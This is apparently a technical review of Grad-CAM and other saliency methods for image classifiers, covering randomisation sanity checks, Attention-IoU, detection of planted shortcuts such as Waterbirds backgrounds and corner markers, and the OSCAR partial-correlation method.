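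A heatmap that hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized cannot reflect what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way, produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a completely random one on an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's bone age. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper variant that Selvaraju and colleagues used in their human studies, also failed this test.

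Randomizing the network's weights did change plain Grad-CAM's maps, because the method combines gradients, which change with random weights above the chosen layer, and feature maps, which change with random weights below it. Grad-CAM also passed a second test, in which researchers compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

The result depends partly on how similarity is measured. When Adebayo and colleagues measured structural similarity (SSIM) on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Smooth, blocky maps may get a high SSIM even when the regions they highlight have moved.

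Passing the tests of Adebayo and colleagues shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it depends on them correctly. A program that drew new random noise each time would also pass. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM can pass and still highlight an image region that the network cannot use. The tests can rule out unsuitable methods, which is how Adebayo and colleagues present them.

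### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Other researchers began to use the test to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change means a better heatmap. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two reasons why this assumption is wrong.

Noise improves the score because it lowers SSIM, which is high when two maps vary together. Binder and colleagues proved that, among pairs of maps that are not negatively correlated, uncorrelated pairs have the lowest expected similarity. A noisy method can therefore score better than an accurate one.

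An accurate map should also stay partly the same when the top layers are randomised. The lower layers remain intact, so any part of the image they ignore remains irrelevant. In Grad-CAM, for example, a cell that is zero in every feature map gets no heat, whatever the weights above it are. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Under the formula in Binder and colleagues' theorem, if one group of inputs to a neuron is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output after randomisation.

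Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated clearly with the old ones. The network's behaviour had changed only partly, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been misleading.

These problems may explain why two kinds of test gave Binder and colleagues contradictory results. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain pixel gradients on the randomisation test, but better when they blurred the highlighted patches and measured the effect on the prediction. They consider the blurring test imperfect too, but it at least uses the trained network that people want to explain. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check.

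Binder and colleagues also cite earlier critics. Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients, a method that had seemed to fail the test, passed once the comparison distinguished positive from negative values. Yona and Greenfeld found that some methods fail because of the task used in the test, not because they ignore the weights.

### Grad-CAM and CRAFT during training

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* applied the original randomisation test and later versions of it. The researchers trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on 80-class subsets of ImageNet. They used ten checkpoints from each of nine training runs, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They compared Grad-CAM with CRAFT, which groups a network's activations into concepts and estimates how much each one affects the prediction.

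Grad-CAM's randomisation scores were zero or very small for all the networks, with no trend as accuracy rose. The researchers concluded that these metrics don't suit Grad-CAM, even though lower is better on this test and the scores look almost perfect. They attributed this to a known problem with how the test handles noise in gradient-based methods.

Their caution is reasonable, but the flat scores alone don't prove that the test is unsuitable. Grad-CAM's formula depends on the network's weights at every stage of training, so a method that passes the test could produce the same flat scores. The contrast with the high SSIM that Adebayo and colleagues measured is more worrying, because it suggests that whether Grad-CAM appears excellent or poor can depend on the similarity measure. In either case, the test cannot show which of two checkpoints has the better Grad-CAM maps.

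The paper's detailed results don't show that Grad-CAM's explanations improved during training, although the summary says that explanations of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more faithful and less sensitive to small changes in the image. The gains in faithfulness came from CRAFT, while Grad-CAM's faithfulness correlation had no consistent trend on any of the architectures. That measure may not suit Grad-CAM anyway, since Caicedo and colleagues found it too fine-grained for the method's large cells.

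Grad-CAM's sensitivity to small changes rose with accuracy, strongly for VGG16 and ResNet50 and slightly for ConvNeXt-Tiny late in training. A developer who tracks only heatmap stability could therefore mistake an improving classifier for a deteriorating one. As accuracy rose, VGG16's maps also became much more concentrated, ResNet50's became somewhat more concentrated, and ConvNeXt-Tiny's changed little. Architecture and training stage both affect the scores, so a difference between two networks may be weak evidence of which features they use.

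### Why more images do not fix the error

Averaging over a dataset removes some errors but not others. Suppose the score for image $n$ is the correct value $s_n$, plus an error $b$ that is the same for every image, plus a random error $e_n$ that averages zero. Over $N$ images, the mean score is:

$$\bar S=\bar s+b+\bar e,\qquad \text{where the typical size of } \bar e \text{ is } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

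Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random errors. With 100 times as many independent images, the random part becomes ten times smaller, but $b$ does not change.

On the joined photographs, Grad-CAM's mean score for heat in the partly blind network's dead zone was 22.7, when the correct value is 0. The spread was 13.4, presumably the standard deviation, so the standard error with 100 images is about 1.3. With 10,000 similar images, the standard error would be about 0.13, but the mean would still be close to 22.7. Similarly, when Rao and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM maps over many grids, the heat on the second dog remained.

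Grad-CAM's error depends on how each network weights different positions, so it may not cancel out when comparing two networks, as a constant error would. Suppose three classifiers share the feature map from the first example, which has a 4 in the top-left corner, representing a lung, and a 4 in the bottom-right corner, representing a hospital's label.

| What determines the class score | HiResCAM heat on the lung | Grad-CAM heat on the lung |
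|---|---|---|
| The lung alone | 100% | 50% |
| The label alone | 0% | 50% |
| The lung and the label equally | 50% | 50% |

Grad-CAM gives the same scaled map for all three. If every X-ray produced this feature map, a score computed only from the heatmaps could not distinguish the classifier that uses the lung from the one that uses the label, no matter how many X-rays it covered. Real feature maps vary more, so such classifiers will rarely be completely indistinguishable.

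Computing HiResCAM as well is a useful precaution that needs only the same single backward pass. If the two methods give clearly different scores, Grad-CAM's gradient averaging has affected the result. Agreement is informative only for networks where the methods can differ, which excludes a standard ResNet at its last layer. For networks like VGG-16, neither map is guaranteed to show the regions the model used, so a developer still has to alter the image and measure how the prediction changes.

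## Do the scores reveal a shortcut that was planted on purpose?

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a classifier's training images, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and see whether a heatmap score changes. This gives them a known answer to test the score against, which ordinary datasets don't provide. The scores have easily revealed some planted shortcuts and failed to reveal others, depending mainly on where the shortcut was and what the researchers already knew about it.

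The tests of Explanation Alignment on coloured squares and hair colour compared one biased network with one unbiased network. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) increased the bias in steps and trained 20 networks at each step to see whether a stronger shortcut changed the score more.

### Attention-IoU

Attention-IoU compares two maps without a threshold. It first divides each map by its total, so that its cells add up to 1. With $a_p$ and $b_p$ for the resulting values in cell $p$, the score is:

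$$\text{Attention-IoU}=\frac{\sum_p a_p\,b_p}{\sum_p\left(\frac{a_p+b_p}{2}\right)^2}$$

Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. For example, the maps (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) overlap in one cell, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their average is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), whose squares add up to 0.375, so the score is 0.25 / 0.375 ≈ 0.67. The ordinary IoU of the same two regions is 0.33, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

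Serianni and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on size, because eyes take up much less of a face than hair. If both regions in the example become twice as wide, the score is still 0.67, but this works only when both grow together. A uniform heatmap scores $4f/(3f+1)$ against a mask that covers a fraction $f$ of the image. That is 0.31 when the mask covers a tenth of the image, 0.57 for a quarter and 0.80 for half, so a score of 0.5 may be good for a small object but poor for a large one.

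The formula gives two measures of bias, both averaged over a dataset. The mask score compares each heatmap with a mask, which the software shrinks to the heatmap's grid. The heatmap score compares the heatmaps for two attributes of the same picture, such as "blond hair" and "male", to see whether they highlight the same places. The researchers also changed Grad-CAM slightly to use the gradient of the output's absolute value, so that a yes-or-no classifier produces a map for "no" as well as "yes".

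### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Serianni and colleagues varied the share of training birds on the matching background from 50%, where the background gives no information about the type of bird, to 100%, where it predicts the type perfectly. Half the test birds were on the wrong background, whatever the share in training.

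As the bias rose from 50% to 100%, the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst, also fell, from 0.81 to 0.21, so the drop in the score reflected the shortcut. The score's standard deviation across the 20 networks was only 0.02 to 0.03, so even a single network at 50% bias would be easy to tell from one at 100%.

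The mask score fell by about 42% and accuracy by about 74%. Serianni and colleagues write that the two proportional falls match almost exactly, but they don't. There is no particular reason to expect a match, since the mask score would stay above 0 even if the heat had nothing to do with the bird. For example, a uniform heatmap would score 0.42 for a bird covering about 15% of the picture. The score falls when accuracy does, but you can't use it to work out how much accuracy was lost.

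This test suits Grad-CAM because the networks were ResNet-18s, where Grad-CAM's gradient averaging normally causes no error at the last convolutional layer. The mask also marks the bird, so the shortcut doesn't have to be specified. Heat on the water, a boat or a tree would lower the score in the same way.

The same property limits the diagnosis. Serianni and colleagues describe three ways a classifier could fail on landbirds over water. It might use the whole background, or one object in it, such as a boat. Or it might use the bird itself but have learned from birds in the wrong poses, for example if landbirds over water were usually in flight. The mask score cannot distinguish between the first two, and it might not drop at all in the third.

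### When two attributes share a place

On CelebA, the portrait dataset from the smile experiments, the mask score was less informative. Serianni and colleagues scored 17 attributes that each correspond to a part of the face, as lipstick does to the mouth, and found no strong relation between mask score and worst-group accuracy. The lipstick classifier, for example, had moderately high worst-group accuracy but a low mask score. Its heatmap highlighted the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, in almost the same pattern as the heatmap for "male".

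The heatmap score reflected this similarity. Across the dataset's attributes, the score against "male" ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick, and it generally rose with the correlation between predictions for the attribute and predictions for "male". The correlation for lipstick was 0.88, so a classifier could do well on lipstick by recognising gender.

Eyeglasses were an exception. Predictions of eyeglasses correlated only weakly with "male" (0.26), yet the heatmap score was 0.86. To find out why, the researchers had to train new gender classifiers, one set on faces with glasses and another on faces without. With glasses, the heat for "male" moved from the eyes to the mouth. They concluded that the eyeglasses and "male" classifiers use different features that happen to be in the same place, which makes the high score a false alarm.

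Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap shows only where the evidence is, not its shape, colour or texture, so two different features in the same region look like one feature.

Their result for blond hair may have the same cause. Blond and wavy hair correlated about equally with "male" (0.34 and 0.37), but blond hair had the higher heatmap score, 0.72 against 0.65. The researchers retrained both classifiers on subsets in which the attribute's correlation with "male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. As the correlation in the data weakened, the heatmap score fell for wavy hair, with a rank correlation of about 0.78, but hardly changed for blond hair.

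One suggested explanation for the high score is that blond hair has a hidden confounder, an unlabelled feature that links it to gender in the pictures. That is possible, but the hair-colour and gender classifiers could also both rely on the hair for separate reasons, which would keep the score high even if the data contained little bias. Altering the suspected features and measuring the predictions would help to decide between these explanations, whereas another heatmap comparison would not.

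### A user who does not know what to look for

A researcher who has masks and attribute labels knows where to look, but an engineer who receives a trained network may have neither. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class trained with the signal. Networks where more than 85% switched counted as relying on the shortcut. Networks where fewer than 10% switched, for every signal and class, counted as normal.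 This check matches the definition of reliance and needs no heatmap.

The study tested four kinds of heatmap based on pixel gradients (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), but not Grad-CAM. It also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction.

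The researchers compared the heatmap for each tagged image with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks, which ignored it.

| Heatmap method | X-rays of hands, relies on tag | X-rays of hands, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
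| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A good detector would give high scores to the networks that rely on the tag and low scores to the others. The hand X-rays show a moderate gap between the two groups. The dogs show almost none, and with plain gradients the normal network's maps were closer than the biased network's to a map that highlights only the tag. Some of this similarity may come from the large areas that are dark in both maps, which SSIM counts as agreement. Still, anyone who relied on these scores would wrongly conclude that many sound networks use the tag.

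The blurred background was the hardest signal. All four methods struggled to indicate it reliably, even when the researchers knew that it was there.

The evidence about unknown shortcuts is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers compared maps from biased and normal networks on images without the signal, reasoning that very similar maps would give an engineer no warning. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored 0.75, but the other three methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so their maps did differ. But an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with, and two sound networks can also produce different maps.

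The user study is better evidence on this point. The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model, and only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating for the biased classifier.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
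|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps made people less confident. With SmoothGrad, median confidence in a normal classifier was 4. But heatmaps didn't lead people to reject the biased classifier, even after a warning. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it.

The later Waterbirds results, which use Grad-CAM, show that a mask of the object can replace knowledge of the shortcut, and that an average over thousands of images can reveal what a person looking at a few maps might miss. But none of the later work described here repeats the blurred-background test with Grad-CAM. That test's most discouraging result therefore still applies to the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried, and whether it applies to Grad-CAM is unknown.

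### A marker in the corner

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes with working code, includes a small demonstration that compares Grad-CAM with plain pixel gradients on a planted shortcut. The network distinguishes cats from cars, and the shortcut is a white 5-by-5-pixel square in one corner. Each method's score is the share of images in which its map peaks in that corner.

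| Network | Test images | Pixel gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | With the marker | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | With the marker | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Without the marker | 56% | 92% |

Both methods separate the two networks almost perfectly when the marker is present. The top row is an important control because if Grad-CAM tended to highlight corners, or any bright square, the network that never learned the shortcut would have produced the same peaks.

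On images without the marker, Grad-CAM's peak still landed in the corner 92% of the time. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more robust detector, because it can reveal the shortcut even in images that don't contain the marker. This is useful for an audit, because a developer who averaged the maps for ordinary images of cats and cars would notice that almost all of them peak in one empty corner, even without knowing about the marker.

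The same heat is harder to interpret as an explanation of a single picture. If the marker accompanied only one class in training, an empty corner is evidence for the other class, so the heat could be right, but it could also be an error caused by Grad-CAM's gradient averaging. Since every rate is a multiple of 4%, each row may be based on as few as 25 images. The test also used only one small network and a marker that never moved, which is about as easy as a shortcut can be.

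### Heat on the background is not always a fault

A network may use the background because the background is informative in the real world too. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that saliency outside the object is a sign of overfitting. They generated six datasets of pictures of 82 kinds of German traffic sign, with 41,000 training images in each dataset. Three datasets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other three used random surroundings. Within each group of three, the camera angle was fixed in one dataset, varied moderately in another and varied strongly in the third.

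They then measured the share of Grad-CAM heat that fell on the sign in 16,400 test images with frontal views and the usual surroundings. Each cell gives the share first after training with random surroundings, then after training with the usual ones.

| Camera variation in training | ConvNeXt-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% / 58.7% | 81.5% / 68.7% | 91.9% / 90.4% |
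| Medium | 62.7% / 58.8% | 81.6% / 70.1% | 91.5% / 92.0% |
| High | 56.1% / 51.1% | 84.4% / 76.7% | 92.0% / 91.6% |

In seven of the nine pairs, training with informative surroundings moved heat from the sign to the background, as expected if the heatmaps reflect what the network uses, but the effect was clear only for ConvNeXt-Tiny. The choice of network affected the heat shares far more than the planted correlation did. A developer who set a pass mark of 80% would reject every ConvNeXt-Small, including those trained with random surroundings, and accept every ResNet-50. The heat shares come from one training run per cell, so the smaller differences, and the two pairs that go the other way, could be due to chance.

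The background did little harm to accuracy. For ConvNeXt-Tiny without camera variation, the share of heat on the sign was 12.8 percentage points lower after training with the usual surroundings. That network was still 99.75% accurate on test images with random surroundings, compared with 99.80% for its counterpart. On test images with the usual surroundings, it was 99.86% accurate, compared with 99.85%. Across all the networks, training with the usual surroundings consistently gave better results on tests with the same surroundings, though the gains were tiny.

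Sielemann and colleagues conclude that highlighting the background is not a defect in itself, and the results support this conclusion. However, the task was so easy that any shortcut could do only limited damage. ConvNeXt-Tiny made a quarter more errors when the surroundings were random, and an increase of that size might matter more on a harder task.

The background can attract heat even when a network does not use the scenery, because a sign's outline is visible only where the sign meets the background, and the outline separates triangular warnings from round prohibitions. The researchers trained further networks on signs of a single shape and measured the heat with Kernel SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding combinations of regions. The share of heat on the sign rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. This fits their explanation that networks rely on the border less when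 every sign has the same shape. But these networks also had only 25 classes to separate instead of 82, which may have contributed to the rise.

### Comparing with a network that predicts the attribute

A developer may suspect that a classifier uses a patient's sex but be unable to mark where sex appears in an X-ray. OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compares the audited classifier with two other networks instead of using a mask. One predicts the sensitive attribute, such as sex. The other is a reference classifier for the original task, trained on data in which the attribute is balanced.

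For each network, OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, averages the heat in each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the audited network ranks the regions like the attribute network, it may be using the attribute. But the two rankings could also agree because any sensible classifier looks at the same parts of the body. OSCAR therefore removes the agreement that the balanced network can explain, using a partial correlation. If $r_{ts}$ is the correlation between the audited and attribute rankings, and $r_{tb}$ and $r_{sb}$ are their correlations with the balanced ranking, it equals:

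$$\rho=\frac{r_{ts}-r_{tb}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}$$

Suppose both networks correlate at 0.8 with the balanced one. If they correlate at 0.64 with each other, their correlations with the balanced network explain all of that similarity, and $\rho$ is 0. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other, $\rho$ is 0.72.

The researchers planted strong biases in three classification tasks: hair colour in portraits, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In the first two, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the link between the label and gender. With Grad-CAM and a ResNet-50, the partial correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 for hair colour and 0.90 to 0.92 for pleural effusion. For Alzheimer's disease, the Grad-CAM result was 0.89.

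They then weakened the bias by raising the share of exceptions to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, so the score followed the strength of the shortcut. The plain correlation between the audited and attribute rankings responded less, which supports using the balanced network. For hair colour, though, the partial correlation became negative while some bias remained in the data, so a value near or below 0 does not prove that a classifier has no shortcut.

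OSCAR's significance test probably overstates significance. It shuffles the regions at random to estimate how much agreement would occur by chance. Neighbouring regions of a smooth Grad-CAM map have similar ranks, and shuffling removes this pattern, so chance agreement looks rarer than it is. The steady response to weaker bias is more convincing because it doesn't depend on that test.

Information inside a network is weaker evidence of reliance than a change in its output. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of the biased hair-colour network with an AUC of 0.982 and from those of the balanced network with an AUC of 0.972. The balanced network's worst-group accuracy was much higher, though, so the two networks did not depend on this information equally.

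Inside the trained network, the researchers also turned down the regions that OSCAR linked to gender and turned up those it linked to hair colour. They chose the strength of the adjustment on three quarters of the test images and measured its effect on the rest. The worst-group accuracy of the biased ResNet-50 rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. With shuffled maps it averaged 21.1%, so the gain depended on which regions were adjusted. The same procedure achieved little on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for InceptionV3. The researchers suggest that this is partly because effusions don't always appear in the same place.

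OSCAR needs no mask, but it needs labels for the attribute, enough balanced data to train two more networks, and images that are roughly aligned. Because it relies on labels, it can test for a suspected shortcut such as sex or age, but it can't reveal one based on an attribute that nobody recorded.

### Shortcuts that move

A median over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in different places. If a region ranks first in 40% of the images and tenth in the rest, its median rank is 10, the same as if it ranked tenth in every image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore made OSCAR's comparison separately for each image, producing one map of regions linked to the shortcut and another of regions linked to the task. It then sorted the images into eight overlapping groups with similar maps.

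The main heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Grad-CAM was only an additional check, so most of the results are better evidence about the general approach than about Grad-CAM. With Grad-CAM and the other methods, the groups helped to find mistakes. The researchers ranked new images by the error rates of the groups they resembled, and the top 20% contained clearly more than 20% of the errors.

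To test whether the maps highlighted the real shortcut, they masked an eighth of each image. If the masked regions contained the shortcut, the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups should shrink. The table shows the change in that gap, in percentage points, for ResNet-50 with maps averaged within groups.

| Dataset and planted link | Shortcut regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked |
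|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits: hair colour and gender | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| Chest X-rays: effusion and sex | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Waterbirds: bird and background | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| Tissue slides: tumour and hospital | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| Skin photographs: melanoma and image source | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |

The task maps pass this test fairly well, because masking the regions they highlight widened the gap in every dataset. The shortcut maps do not pass, because masking their regions shrank the gap only on the chest X-rays, where random masks shrank it about as much. The result was more encouraging when the researchers used each X-ray's own map instead of its group's. The gap then shrank by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random masks.

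Masking may fail to remove the shortcut even when the map locates it correctly. On Waterbirds, hiding an eighth of the image leaves plenty of water visible. The random masks are also an unequal control, because they avoided regions with high shortcut scores and so were more likely to cover the bird. That alone could explain why random masking did more harm on Waterbirds than masking the shortcut.

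Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which can affect the colour and texture of the whole slide. A mask can't remove such a shortcut without removing the tissue too. Achara and colleagues found that suppressing the shortcut regions inside the network also did not reliably reduce the gap on the tissue slides and skin photographs, which they attribute to cues like staining, scanner properties and texture.

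Another limitation of their maps is that a highlighted region may be one that gets less heat from both the audited and attribute networks than the balanced network would predict. Such regions count towards the shortcut, as do regions that get more heat than predicted from both.

### What makes a shortcut detectable

Grad-CAM scores detect a shortcut best when it occupies a small, visible area away from the object, and when someone either knows where it is or has a mask of the object. A score based on location only works if the shortcut is in a particular place, and staining or background lighting may not be. If the shortcut is visible, a person can recognise it by looking where the map is hot. If it lies outside the object, heat on it lowers the map's agreement with the object's mask, even if nobody suspected that shortcut.

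Scores based on an object mask can't reveal a shortcut inside the object, and a finer mask that separates the object's parts may not help. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) reports that information leaks between the parts of one object, even in models that are better at keeping information local. Heat on a bird's wing could then reflect evidence from its beak, so scoring each part separately could credit the wrong part.

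When no one has planted a shortcut, researchers must suspect a specific one before they can test for it. Tian and Cohen (2026), in *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM*, looked for shortcuts in a network that sorts clips of televised basketball into eight classes by the type of shot and its outcome. Such a network might rely on the scoreboard instead of the ball. They first blurred the areas that the heatmaps highlighted most strongly in 1,121 test clips, in steps, and the network's confidence fell much faster than when they blurred random areas. This suggests that the heatmaps highlighted something the network uses.

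Tian and Cohen then looked through 20 heatmaps, saw that the heat was mostly near the centre of the frame, and blurred a central square in every clip. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 43.7%, compared with 50.9% when they blurred a square of the same size in a random position. They conclude that the network relies on the central region, which usually contains the shooter and the net.

The extra drop of 7.2 percentage points probably understates the importance of the centre. The frames were 112 pixels wide and the squares 60, so a random square that fits inside the frame always overlaps the central one and covers about 61% of it on average. Smaller squares, or a control limited to the edges, would have given a clearer contrast.

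A stronger result for the centre would still not rule out a shortcut. The central square can include part of the crowd, which some heatmaps for three-point shots also highlighted. A network can also use the players and the scoreboard together. Tian and Cohen suggest masking the scoreboard and the crowd in future work. Swapping the scoreboard for one from a clip with a different outcome would be a more direct test of whether the network uses it, because the picture would still look like a normal broadcast and only the suspected shortcut would change.
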